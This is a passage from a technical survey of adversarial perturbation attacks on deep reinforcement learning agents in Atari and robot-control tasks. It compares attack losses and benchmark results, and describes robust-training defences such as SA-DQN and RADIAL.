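An attacker who minimises the probability of the agent's preferred action, A, chooses "mostly B", which cuts that probability to 0.20. This slightly helps the agent, because B is only slightly worse than A and the worst action, C, becomes less likely. An attacker who maximises the probability of the worst action or minimises the expected Q-value chooses "mostly C".

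The divergence loss selects "mostly A", which makes the agent more certain of the action it already preferred. An agent that always takes its most probable action would therefore play exactly as before. Divergence measures how far the probabilities move in any direction, so it is large when the probabilities of B and C fall almost to zero. The Bhattacharyya distance is also largest for "mostly A", at 0.14 compared with 0.11 for each of the others.

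Zhang and colleagues designed the MAD attack for continuous actions, such as the forces applied by a robot's motors, where this cannot happen. Their agents draw each action from a bell curve with mean m(x) and a fixed spread Σ. The divergence then reduces to half of

(m(x) − m(x′))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m(x) − m(x′)),

which can only grow if the average action changes.

### Why the divergence loss needs noise to start

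The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the clean input is its minimum. The gradient at a smooth minimum is zero, and a short calculation confirms it. Write q_a for p_a(x′). Only the part −Σ p_a log q_a depends on the perturbed input, and its gradient is

−Σ (p_a / q_a) · ∇q_a.

At the clean input, q_a equals p_a, so each ratio is 1 and the sum becomes −Σ ∇q_a = −∇(Σ q_a). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. FGSM with this loss therefore leaves the frame unchanged, except where rounding errors alter pixels. The Bhattacharyya distance has the same problem, since its gradient at the clean input is −½ Σ ∇q_a. Lowering p_y, the probability of the agent's preferred action, avoids the problem because the clean input is not normally a minimum or maximum of p_y.

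The usual remedy for the zero gradient at the clean input is PGD's random start. Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem but used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics instead. Their attack begins at the clean input and adds fresh Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step, before taking the sign. Because the gradient is zero at the first step, the noise alone moves every pixel by one step length in a random direction. This is effectively a random start, although the attack continues to add noise at later steps.

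This random first step can influence where the attack ends. Close to the clean input, the divergence grows with the square of the perturbation, so a perturbation and its opposite produce almost the same divergence. If one makes the agent less certain of its preferred action, the other makes it more certain, and the random step may determine which one the attack follows.

### Lowering a value without changing the action

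An attack that minimizes the critic's estimate of future reward can leave the agent playing well. For example, a DQN agent might have Q-values of 1.0 for "up" and 0.5 for "down". A perturbation that makes the position look nearly lost might change them to 0.2 and −0.3. Both values fall by 0.8, but "up" still has the higher one, so the agent makes the same move and loses nothing.

The attacker needs the value of the new action in the *true* state, Q(x, π(x′)), where π(x′) is the action that the agent takes when it sees the perturbed input. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula published by Pattanaik and co-authors instead takes the gradient of Q(x′, π(x′)). That gradient has two parts:

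∂Q/∂x′ + (∂Q/∂π) · (∂π/∂x′).

The first part of the gradient describes how the perturbation changes the critic's value estimate through the frame itself, which is irrelevant to the game. The second describes how the perturbation changes the action and how that change affects the value. Pattanaik and co-authors partly compensated for the irrelevant part by trying random points along the gradient direction and keeping the one with the lowest Q(x, π(x′)). Zhang and colleagues found that removing the first part made the attack more successful.

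The correction requires a critic that scores individual actions. PPO's critic estimates only the value of a state, V(x), so an attacker who minimises V(x′) is using a loss with no term for the action. Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on PPO agents controlling three simulated robots, which are continuous-control tasks rather than Atari games, and ran 50 episodes for each result.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Minimise V(x′) | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
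|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On two of the three robots, minimising V(x′) did no more damage than random noise. In *Robust Sarsa*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, the attacker watches the agent play and trains a new Q-network for the agent's fixed policy instead of using the agent's own critic. The attacker then minimises Q(x, π(x′)). The training penalises Q-values that change sharply when the action changes slightly, because they would lead the attacker to choose actions that the network wrongly rates as bad. Removing the penalty weakened the attack on Hopper, where the agent's return rose from 779 to 2,757, and on Walker2d, where it rose from 914 to 2,225. On Humanoid, removing it strengthened the attack, and the return fell from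 1,036 to 716.

### Comparisons on Atari

Sun and colleagues compared several of these losses on the same Atari agents, seven trained with DQN and six with A2C. Each figure is an average over 1,000 episodes, and all the attacks obeyed the same maximum-norm limit. The epsilons ranged from 0.0002 to 0.005, or from a twentieth of a grey level to a little over one. Such small budgets make differences between attacks easier to see, since at larger budgets several attacks might reduce the score to its minimum. The worst-action loss does not apply to the A2C agents because they have no Q-network.

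| Agent and game | Epsilon | No attack | Lower the favourite | The same, with momentum | Raise the worst action | Maximise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 |
| DQN, Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 |
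| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 869 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 130 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 | – | 304 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 179 | – | 46 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 18 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,062 | 940 | – | 1,482 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 139 | 134 | – | 196 |
| A2C, Road Runner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | 5,410 | – | 31,856 |

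Lowering the score of the agent's preferred action was the most reliable choice. With momentum, it gave the lowest or joint-lowest return of these four attacks on 11 of the 13 agents. Random noise of the same size had little effect on most agents.

The worst-action loss did poorly even though its target is more harmful, likely because the perturbation budgets were small. Suppose the agent's preferred action leads the second-best by 1 and the worst by 3, and the perturbation can change any gap by at most 1.41. The second-best action can then overtake the preferred one, but the worst cannot. An attacker who aims only at the worst action may use the whole budget without changing the agent's choice. In Road Runner, where the worst-action loss did best, the standard deviation of the return was 12,331, more than twice the average. Scores in that game cannot be negative, so the attack must have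 ruined most episodes and left some nearly intact.

The divergence loss barely affected the DQN agent in Boxing or the A2C agent in Pong, yet it almost eliminated the score of the A2C agent in Seaquest. It could have failed because it made some agents more certain of their preferred action, but Sun and colleagues' figures cannot confirm this. They also compared complete attacks, so part of any difference may come from the search procedure rather than the loss. The standard deviations measure variation between episodes, so they cannot be used to judge how the ranking would change for separately trained agents.

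The ranking is different in continuous control. Sun and colleagues also attacked PPO agents on four simulated robots, and on three of them the divergence loss did far more damage than noise. On HalfCheetah, for example, noise reduced the return from 7,117 to 5,486 and the divergence loss reduced it to 1,836. Robust Sarsa was stronger still on all four. The damage also depends on the individual agent. At the same epsilon, the divergence loss cut the return of Sun and colleagues' Walker agent by over a third and that of Zhang and colleagues' Walker2d agent by about 3 per cent.

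All of these losses concern one decision at a time, but making each decision worse does not necessarily produce the worst episode. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) proves this using a small grid world with one square worth +1 and another worth −1. The best route to the reward turns right at a particular square, and so does every route to the penalty. An attacker who always discourages the best action makes the agent less likely to turn right there, and therefore less likely to reach the penalty.

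Aiming for the worst action does not fully solve this. A Q-value assumes that the agent plays normally after the current move, an assumption that Qiaoben and colleagues note in earlier targeted attacks generally. But an attacker who perturbs every frame will also interfere with the next move. If this keeps the agent from recovering, an action other than the one with the lowest Q-value may do more harm.

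## From altered action scores to a lower game score

The losses in the previous section measure how a perturbation changes the network's output. The game score depends on four steps that follow.

1. The perturbation shifts the action scores for one input.
2. The agent takes a different action from the one it would have taken on the clean input. A DQN agent does so only if another action moves into first place, while an agent that samples its actions does so a little more or less often.
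3. The emulator carries out that action in the true game, so the next true frame is different.
4. The agent collects less reward, at once or later.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the third step as P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, π(·| s̃ₜ)). The next true state depends on the present true state sₜ and the agent's action, so the perturbed state s̃ₜ affects it only by changing that action.

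### The change in return as a sum of advantages

What an action costs depends on what the agent would have done instead. Let V(s) be the reward that the unattacked agent can expect from the true state s until the end of the episode. Let Q(s, a) be the same expectation if the agent first takes action a and then plays on as usual. (The earlier definition of Q-values assumed the best possible play afterwards, whereas here the agent continues with its own trained policy.) The *advantage* of action a is

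A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

It is positive if a is better than the policy's usual choice and negative if a is worse.

Now follow the agent through an attacked episode, in which it meets the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, takes action aₜ in state sₜ and receives the reward rₜ. By definition, Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), so

A(sₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)].

When we add these up over the episode, every V between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. The last V is zero because the game is over. This leaves the total reward minus V(s₀), and the average of V(s₀) is the clean return. Therefore

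return under attack − clean return = E[A(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the expectation is over episodes played *under attack*. Researchers call this identity the performance difference lemma. If rewards are discounted, the term for step t also carries a factor of γᵗ, but the game score is undiscounted.

The identity is exact for a perturbation of any size, provided that the attacker does not change the game itself. The perturbed frames do not appear in it, so two attacks that lead to the same actions lower the score by the same amount, however different the frames look. For an agent that samples its actions, one decision contributes Σ pₐ(x′) · A(s, a) on average. This differs only by a constant from the expected Q-value of the agent's behaviour, the last loss in the previous section's table.

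The advantages are hard to measure. A critic learns its values from ordinary play, so its estimates may be poor in positions that the agent reaches only under attack. An experimenter can avoid the critic by saving the emulator's state, forcing the action in question and letting the unattacked agent finish the game several times.

### A toy game of Pong

In Kos and Song's Pong experiments, attacking every tenth frame took about 125 injections per episode, so an episode lasted roughly 1,250 decisions. The toy game is similar in length, since an unattacked agent wins 21–0 in 21 rallies of 60 decisions each. In every rally, the ball takes 30 decisions to reach the agent's side. The paddle starts 10 steps from where it has to be and moves one step per decision. The agent returns the ball, and the opponent misses it 30 decisions later.

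An attacker now makes the paddle move the wrong way at every decision. After w wrong moves, 30 − w decisions remain and the paddle is 10 + w steps from its target. If the attack stopped there, the agent could still reach the ball as long as 10 + w ≤ 30 − w, or w ≤ 10. The first ten wrong moves therefore have an advantage of zero, and the eleventh loses the point. The remaining nineteen also have an advantage of zero, because the point is already lost.

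Losing a point usually lowers the agent's final margin by only 1, even though it turns a reward of +1 into −1. The game runs until one side has 21 points, so the unattacked agent would still win its 21, and the final score would be 21–1 instead of 21–0. The last point is different because losing it ends the game. If the opponent leads 20–0, the agent's decisive mistake loses that point and the 21 points it would still have won, so that single move has an advantage of −22.

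| Wrong moves | Number in the episode | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten in each rally | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Eleventh, in the first 20 rallies | 20 | −1 | −20 |
| Eleventh, in the last rally | 1 | −22 | −22 |
| Last nineteen in each rally | 399 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 630 | | −42 |

The return falls from 21, the game's maximum, to −21, its minimum. Of the 630 wrong actions, 609 add nothing to the sum of rewards.

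This doesn't mean that the attacker could have left out the first ten wrong moves. Each has a zero advantage because an agent left alone could still recover from it, but together they use up the time for recovery, and without them the eleventh would have been harmless too. The sum charges the whole point to the move after which recovery is impossible. (One wrong step just before the ball arrives would also lose the point, which is why some attackers choose their frames.)

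The toy game also has a sharp threshold. If an attacker forces ten wrong moves per rally, which changes a third of the agent's actions while the ball approaches, the agent still wins 21–0, but if the attacker forces eleven, it loses 0–21. The threshold is less clear-cut in real Pong because the paddle covers several pixels and the ball changes speed, but a small increase in epsilon can plausibly still cause a large drop in score.

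### When a changed action does not lower the return

FGSM makes the agent's highest-scoring action less likely, on the assumption that any other action is worse. By the identity, this lowers the game score only if the new action has a negative advantage in the true state.

Switching between duplicate actions fails this condition exactly. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects. If they divide into three pairs, one in five of the possible switches from one action to another changes nothing on the screen. Switching between actions with nearly equal values fails the condition approximately, as with the paddle's first moves in the toy game. Some switches even help. No action has a positive advantage for an agent that always picks the best action by its own true Q-values, but trained agents make mistakes on clean frames, and an attack might correct any of them.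 In the previous section's example with actions A, B and C, the perturbation that most reduced the probability of the favourite action raised the expected Q-value from 0.77 to 0.83, so that decision added 0.06 to the agent's return.

The share of changed actions is therefore a poor guide to how much the score falls. Sun, Liu and colleagues measured both on Freeway, using a DQN agent defended by a diffusion model that cleans its input. Rotating the picture by one degree changed 26.9 per cent of the agent's actions and left it with a score of 27.2. Their own attack, which redraws parts of the scene with another diffusion model, changed fewer actions, 22.8 per cent, but lowered the score to 21.8. Two noise-like attacks with a limit of 15/255 both left a score of 29.0, although one changed 3.2 per cent of the actions and the other 10.3 per cent. Each score is an average over only ten runs, but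 the gap between 27.2 and 21.8 is larger than the reported standard deviations of 0.7 and 3.2.

Wrong actions lower the score more gradually in Freeway than in Pong. The player guides a chicken across a busy road as many times as possible in a fixed time, and each crossing scores one point. A step backwards usually loses only a moment, and therefore a small fraction of a point. An attacker must therefore cause many wrong actions that stop the chicken or send it back.

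### The white-box experiment of 2017

Huang and colleagues measured only the return, the last step in this chain. For each of 12 combinations of game (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and training algorithm (DQN, TRPO and A3C), they trained five networks from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that performed within 80 per cent of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations. Some combinations had fewer than three, and Seaquest with A3C had only one, so there were at most 34 networks in total. FGSM works best against strong agents, so keeping only high-scoring networks favours the attack.

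The experiments applied FGSM to every input, in its maximum-norm, l2 and l1 versions, at several values of epsilon. Each reported return is undiscounted and averaged over ten episodes. The return fell substantially in every game and for every training algorithm. In many cases, a maximum-norm perturbation with an epsilon of 0.001 cut it by at least half. The l1 version lowered the return the most.

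DQN agents were the most vulnerable of the three, especially under maximum-norm perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is how the agents choose actions from their scores. If a perturbation lowers the top action's probability from 0.60 to 0.35 and raises another's to 0.40, an agent that always takes the most probable action switches every time. An agent that samples its actions, as those trained with A3C and TRPO do, still takes its original choice 35 per cent of the time.

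The training also differed in ways unrelated to the algorithms themselves. TRPO and A3C each ran for 200 million steps. DQN ran for two days on a different type of machine, and Huang and colleagues don't report its total steps. The code for the three algorithms came from three separate projects. With one to three networks per combination, these differences could account for part of the gap.

Later results are consistent with this. Sun, Zheng and colleagues, whose scores appear in the previous section, attacked DQN and A2C agents in Pong, Alien and Tutankham. In all three games the A2C agent lost fewer points than the DQN agent, even though it was attacked with a larger epsilon.

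The uncertainty of an average over ten episodes is about a third of the variation between single episodes. If scores typically vary by half their average, the mean is uncertain by about 16 per cent, so ten episodes are enough to detect a halving of the score but not a 10 per cent difference. The small number of networks is a second limit, which running more episodes would not fix. Networks trained with the same algorithm can differ in how easily they fail, and one to three networks are too few to estimate by how much. The evidence that small perturbations can ruin well-trained agents is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the algorithms.

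### Is it the gradient or just the disturbance?

Huang and colleagues did not compare their attacks with random noise, so their results alone cannot show that the direction of the perturbation matters. Kos and Song made this comparison on an A3C agent playing Pong from single frames of 42 by 42 pixels. They trained the agent until it achieved the best possible reward for a number of episodes, then added either random noise or an FGSM perturbation to every frame.

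Noise with a limit of 0.02 had little effect, but a limit of 0.05 severely reduced the return. FGSM succeeded at much lower levels, with epsilons of 0.001 and 0.005. Kos and Song describe FGSM as "an order of magnitude" more effective than noise in one place and "orders of magnitude" more effective in another. If FGSM at 0.001 does more harm than noise at 0.02, then noise needs a limit more than 20 times as large as FGSM's epsilon to do the same harm.

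Kos and Song's noise was one-sided. At a limit of 0.05, it brightened the whole picture by 0.025 on average, or about six grey levels, and varied each pixel by up to 0.025 either side of that average. We can't tell whether the brightening or the variation hurt the agent. In the linear model, symmetric noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.042 to match FGSM at 0.001 on an input of this size. Kos and Song's noise did severe damage with a standard deviation of only 0.014, so either the brightening contributed or FGSM at 0.001 was stronger than it needed to be.

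Their main conclusion holds despite the flaw. If the brightening was harmful, purely random noise would have lowered the score even less than the noise they tested. If it was harmless, the remaining noise still changed pixels by up to 25 times as much as FGSM did. A cleaner control would change every pixel by the same epsilon as FGSM, with random signs.

Kos and Song's map of chosen actions around one Pong frame, described earlier, contains small patches. If these patches are real and not a product of sparse sampling, a larger perturbation may not be more harmful, because a longer step in the same direction can land in a patch where the agent chooses its original action again.

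They drew the same map for two retrained agents, one exposed to noise and the other to FGSM perturbations during further training. If anything, the patches looked smaller, even though retraining had made agents more resistant to FGSM. One frame per agent is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the identity. A map of actions shows how easily the agent's choice changes near a frame, but not how much each change would lower the game score.

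### Nine more undefended agents

Four years later, Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues repeated the attack that perturbs every input, using different code and mostly different games. They trained nine agents, one for each pairing of an algorithm (DQN, PPO or A2C) with a game (Pong, Breakout or Freeway), and averaged each agent's return over ten episodes at each epsilon from 0 to 0.01. They used different random seeds for training and testing.

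Random noise caused no significant drop at these levels. FGSM was the most effective of the attacks compared, and at an epsilon of 0.01 it destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent on Freeway. At that epsilon, the DQN agents' return fell from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway, which means the chicken never got across in any of the ten episodes.

Their results support both 2017 studies, since they show the same damage and the same gap between FGSM and noise. Only Pong and DQN overlap fully with Huang and colleagues' experiment. The exception on Freeway fits with DQN agents being weaker, but it is a single PPO agent.

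Larger perturbations did not help the attacker against the undefended Pong agent. Under FGSM, the agent's average return was −21.0 at an epsilon of 0.01, −19.9 at 0.02 and −20.5 at 0.05. The return at 0.01 was already the minimum, so it could not fall further, and a difference of about one point in the average over ten games may be chance. The rise could also occur because the inputs that lead to each action form fragmented regions, or because the linear approximation becomes less accurate as epsilon grows.

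### Agents that remember what they saw

Recent image-based agents often contain a *world model*, a network trained to predict how the environment will develop. DreamerV3, a widely used example, combines each new image with an internal state carried over from the previous step and chooses its action from the result. A perturbed frame therefore enters the internal state and may alter the action several steps later, even if the frames are clean by then. The agents of 2017 use only their current stack of frames, so once a perturbed frame has left the stack, it affects the game only through the actions it has already changed.

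*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents of this type on simulated robots, which the agents control from camera images. It attacked them on 20 tasks with FGSM and ten-step PGD, using five losses and averaging over 20 runs. Scores are averaged over a range of epsilons, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.93 on ten of the tasks without any attack, 0.82 under random noise, and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the five gradient attacks. Gradient attacks thus still lower scores more than random noise does in agents with a quite different design, though the perturbations were far larger than in the early Atari work, with epsilons up to at least 0.12.

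Zhang, Tan and colleagues also found that attacking only the first half of an episode usually did more harm than attacking only the second. For R2-Dreamer on four tasks, the five gradient attacks left an average of 0.71 when applied in the first half and 0.78 when applied in the second. They attribute the difference to errors that persist in the agent's internal state. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because an early attack also leaves the robot in a worse position with more of the episode still to play, which would hurt an agent without memory too.

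*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attacked DreamerV3 agents trained on 26 Atari games. For each game, a program searched for the most effective combination of attack method, epsilon and number of steps. It scored combinations mainly on lost reward, but also added points for changed actions and deducted points for long running times. The epsilons it selected ranged from 8/255 to 26/255, or about 0.03 to 0.10. These are 30 to 100 times the 0.001 at which many agents lost half their return in 2017, so the results don't show that DreamerV3 is as fragile as those agents were. The paper also didn't compare the attacks with plain noise, which can itself do harm at such sizes.

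They measured damage as the normalised drop, (clean return − attacked return) / (|clean return| + 1). This cannot reach 1 in games without negative scores, but in Pong it can approach or exceed 2. They also counted how often the agent's most probable action changed.

| Game | Epsilon × 255 | Actions changed | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 | 32% | 1.97 |
| Breakout | 10 | 48% | 0.88 |
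| Freeway | 10 | 52% | 0.00 |
| Seaquest | 10 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Private Eye | 10 | 70% | 7.15 |
| Bank Heist | 20 | 74% | 0.97 |
| Hero | 20 | 76% | 0.64 |

Pong had the smallest share of changed actions of all 26 games but one of the largest losses in score. If the clean return was 19, a drop of 1.97 means a return of about −20 under attack. In Seaquest, the attack changed twice the share of actions but lowered the score by about a quarter. The toy game suggests that Pong is so vulnerable because one badly timed move loses a point, with no second chance at the ball.

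In the table, the drop in Freeway is exactly zero for every attack method and every search procedure, which suggests that this agent scored nothing even without an attack. If so, the row is not evidence that the agent resisted the attacks. In Private Eye, where players can lose points, the agent finished far below zero, and dividing by its clean return produced a very large number. This one game raises the average drop over all 26 games from 0.79 to 1.03, so the median, 0.81, better describes a typical agent.

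In Guo and colleagues' results, individual attack methods sometimes raised the score. One method, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the action, as DeepFool does. It was the strongest method in Pong but weak in most other games. In Bank Heist, for example, its drop was 0.09, compared with 0.97 for a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Agents scored higher under FAB than without an attack in Q*bert, Kung-Fu Master and Private Eye, where the drops were −0.03, −0.11 and −3.29. The first two gains may be chance, but the gain in Private Eye was more than three times the clean return.

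## Gradient attacks as a test of robustly trained agents

Researchers now use gradient attacks mainly to test agents trained to resist them. Small perturbations ruin the performance of ordinary Atari agents so reliably that researchers would learn little from another demonstration. In a test, the experimenter fixes the perturbation size, epsilon, attacks every frame, and records how much of its clean score the agent keeps.

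### An adversary between the game and the agent

Zhang and colleagues formalized the setting for these tests in 2020 as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, the probabilities of moving between states and a discount factor γ. The state-adversarial version adds, for each state s, a set B(s) of observations that an adversary may show the agent in place of s. Each step runs as follows.

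1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent chooses its action by looking at ν(s).
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from s, which the adversary has not touched.

In the Atari experiments, B(s) contains every input within epsilon of the true one under the maximum norm.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one.

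| Policy | Value from states 1, 2 and 3, no adversary | The same, strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Toss a coin every time | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

The best ordinary policy loses all its reward, because the adversary can show state 2 whenever the agent is in state 1, and state 1 whenever it is anywhere else. The attack doesn't reduce the reward of the other three policies, because they ignore what they see. Since an agent can be perfectly robust and still play badly, its score under attack should be reported alongside its clean score.

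In this example, no policy is best from every starting state. To earn 100 from state 2, an agent must stay no matter what it sees. But an agent that always stays never leaves state 1, where choosing by coin toss would have earned it 50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a state-adversarial process may have no optimal policy, whereas an ordinary finite one always does.

They could still bound the damage. The most that any adversary can take from the agent's value is α times the largest *total variation distance* between the agent's action probabilities on a true state and on an allowed observation. (This distance is half the sum of the differences in probability.) The constant is

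α = 2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · (largest reward).

With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802. Two values in such a game can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01. For a DQN agent, the distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 otherwise, so the bound guarantees no loss in the first case and is uninformative in the second. In practice, the bound served to justify training the agent to choose the same action for every observation in B(s).

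### The training penalty, step by step

Zhang and colleagues turned this goal into a penalty for DQN agents and called the result SA-DQN. It makes a few additions to the usual DQN training.

1. The algorithm draws a batch of 32 remembered transitions from the agent's past play.
2. For each state s in the batch, it notes the action a* that currently has the highest Q-value.
3. It looks for the observation in B(s) at which some other action has the largest lead over a*.
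4. The penalty is that lead, or −c if the lead is below −c, where c is a small positive constant.
5. The algorithm adds the penalty, multiplied by a weight between 0.005 and 0.02, to the ordinary Q-learning loss and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the sum.

Zhang and colleagues' agents did not stack frames, so here the linear agent from the earlier worked example sees a single frame of 7,056 pixels. At an epsilon of 1/255, an attacker can change the gap between two actions by 7,056 × 0.05 / 255 ≈ 1.38. If the preferred action leads by 1 on the clean frame, the worst perturbation puts the other action 0.38 ahead, and the penalty is 0.38. Training can reduce the penalty by widening the lead or by making the network less sensitive to individual pixels. Once the preferred action leads by c at the worst observation, the penalty stops changing and only the ordinary loss still affects training.

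Step 3 takes the most computation. PGD can search for the worst observation but may miss it, so training may leave a weakness in place. The alternative is a *convex relaxation*, which calculates an upper limit on the rival's lead over all of B(s) at once. Its simplest form, *interval bound propagation*, computes a range for every pixel, then for every unit in the first layer, and so on up to the Q-values.

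These ranges are safe but often too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval propagation treats the two units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues considered interval propagation alone too inaccurate for stable training and used a tighter relaxation. On one graphics card, ordinary DQN training took about 15 hours. Training with the penalty took about 50 hours with the tighter relaxation and about 40 without it.

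The penalty took effect gradually during the 6 million training steps. The first 1.5 million steps had no penalty, then epsilon rose from 0 to 1/255 over the next 4 million and stayed there for the last 500,000.

### Penalising only the harmful overlaps

The SA-DQN penalty treats all changes of action alike, although many are harmless in Pong. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed a method called RADIAL that takes the cost of a change into account. It uses interval bounds to find the lowest Q-value that the chosen action can have within epsilon, L, and the highest that each rival can have, U. If D is the rival's disadvantage on the clean frame, then each rival adds

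D · max(0, U − L + D/2)

to the loss. (Rivals that look better than the chosen action have a D of 0.) The algorithm minimises a weighted average of this sum and the ordinary loss.

Suppose that the chosen action has a Q-value of 1.0, that two alternatives have 0.9 and 0, and that perturbations can move each value by up to 0.3. The first alternative's range overlaps with that of the chosen action, since it can rise to 1.2 while the chosen action falls to 0.7. Its bracket is 0.55, but its D is only 0.1, so it adds 0.055. The second alternative cannot overtake the chosen action, but it still adds 0.1 because the D/2 term requires a safety margin proportional to the value lost by choosing the wrong action. SA-DQN's penalty would apply only to the first alternative.

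RADIAL also trained faster. It took 17 hours on Oikarinen and colleagues' hardware, including the ordinary training that came first, while SA-DQN took 35.

### Atari scores under PGD

Oikarinen and colleagues attacked both kinds of agent on every frame with ten-step PGD. The table gives average scores over 20 runs. Both kinds had trained against an epsilon of 1/255, so the last two columns test them on larger perturbations than those used in training.

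| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −20 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | Ordinary DQN | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33 | 33 | 33 | 29 |
| Bank Heist | Ordinary DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
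| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| Road Runner | Ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

At 1/255, both methods preserve almost the whole clean score in all four games. They usually do little harm to ordinary play, though SA-DQN's lost crossings in Freeway are the clearest exception. Simply training on attacked frames does far worse. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half the frames during training, the agent's clean score in Pong dropped to 10, and ten-step PGD still reduced it to −21. The version of SA-DQN that uses PGD in its training falls in between. Under attack, it kept its score of 21 in Pong but fell from 34 to 24 in Freeway and from 34,032 to 20,402 in Road Runner.

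RADIAL agents also resisted attacks in unfamiliar scenes. Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of FruitBot, a game that generates new levels automatically, and tested them on the full range of levels. An attack of size 5/255 lowered the ordinary agent's score from 26.1 to 8.5 and the RADIAL agent's from 26.1 to 25.8.

Tekgul and Marchal independently tested SA-DQN agents, using the networks that Zhang and colleagues had released. In Pong, the agent kept its full score of 21 under FGSM at an epsilon of 0.01 but fell to −14.6 at 0.02. These results agree with the table, where SA-DQN survives 3/255 (0.012) and fails at 5/255 (0.020). The Pong agent therefore withstands perturbations up to about three times its training limit and then fails abruptly, as the paddle did in the toy game. In Freeway, the score again declined more gradually, to 29.8 at 0.02 and 21.1 at 0.05.

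At 0.02, perturbations that Tekgul and Marchal had computed in advance, without seeing the current frame, hurt the Pong agent more than FGSM did, leaving its score between −20.5 and −21. The FGSM average comes from ten episodes with a standard deviation of 8.8, so it is uncertain by nearly 3 points. Even so, testing with FGSM alone would have made the agent look somewhat more robust than it was.

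### Why a good score under attack can mislead

An agent that withstands one gradient attack may still be vulnerable to others. Oikarinen and colleagues' *undefended* A3C agent kept all 21 points in Pong under PGD at an epsilon of 3/255, while the A2C agent that Sun and colleagues attacked in the same game dropped to −4 at an epsilon over twenty times smaller. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that their network's pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, absorb small changes, and that A3C's more random training also helps. The attack could also have failed because the gradient vanished, and counting the zeros in the gradient would distinguish this explanation from theirs.

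Zhang and colleagues typically set the step length to epsilon divided by the number of steps, so a pixel that starts in the wrong direction cannot reach the opposite limit. RoAd-RL's default steps have the same limitation. Because it applies to 50 steps as much as to 10, Zhang and colleagues' finding that the extra steps did SA-DQN no further harm is weaker evidence than it appears.

Even a perfect search would maximise only a one-step loss. To estimate what a better attacker might do, Oikarinen and colleagues introduced the *greedy worst-case reward*. At each decision, the evaluator uses bounds on the network's output to list every action that some perturbation within epsilon might cause, without having to find the perturbation itself. It then makes the agent take the listed action with the lowest Q-value on the clean frame.

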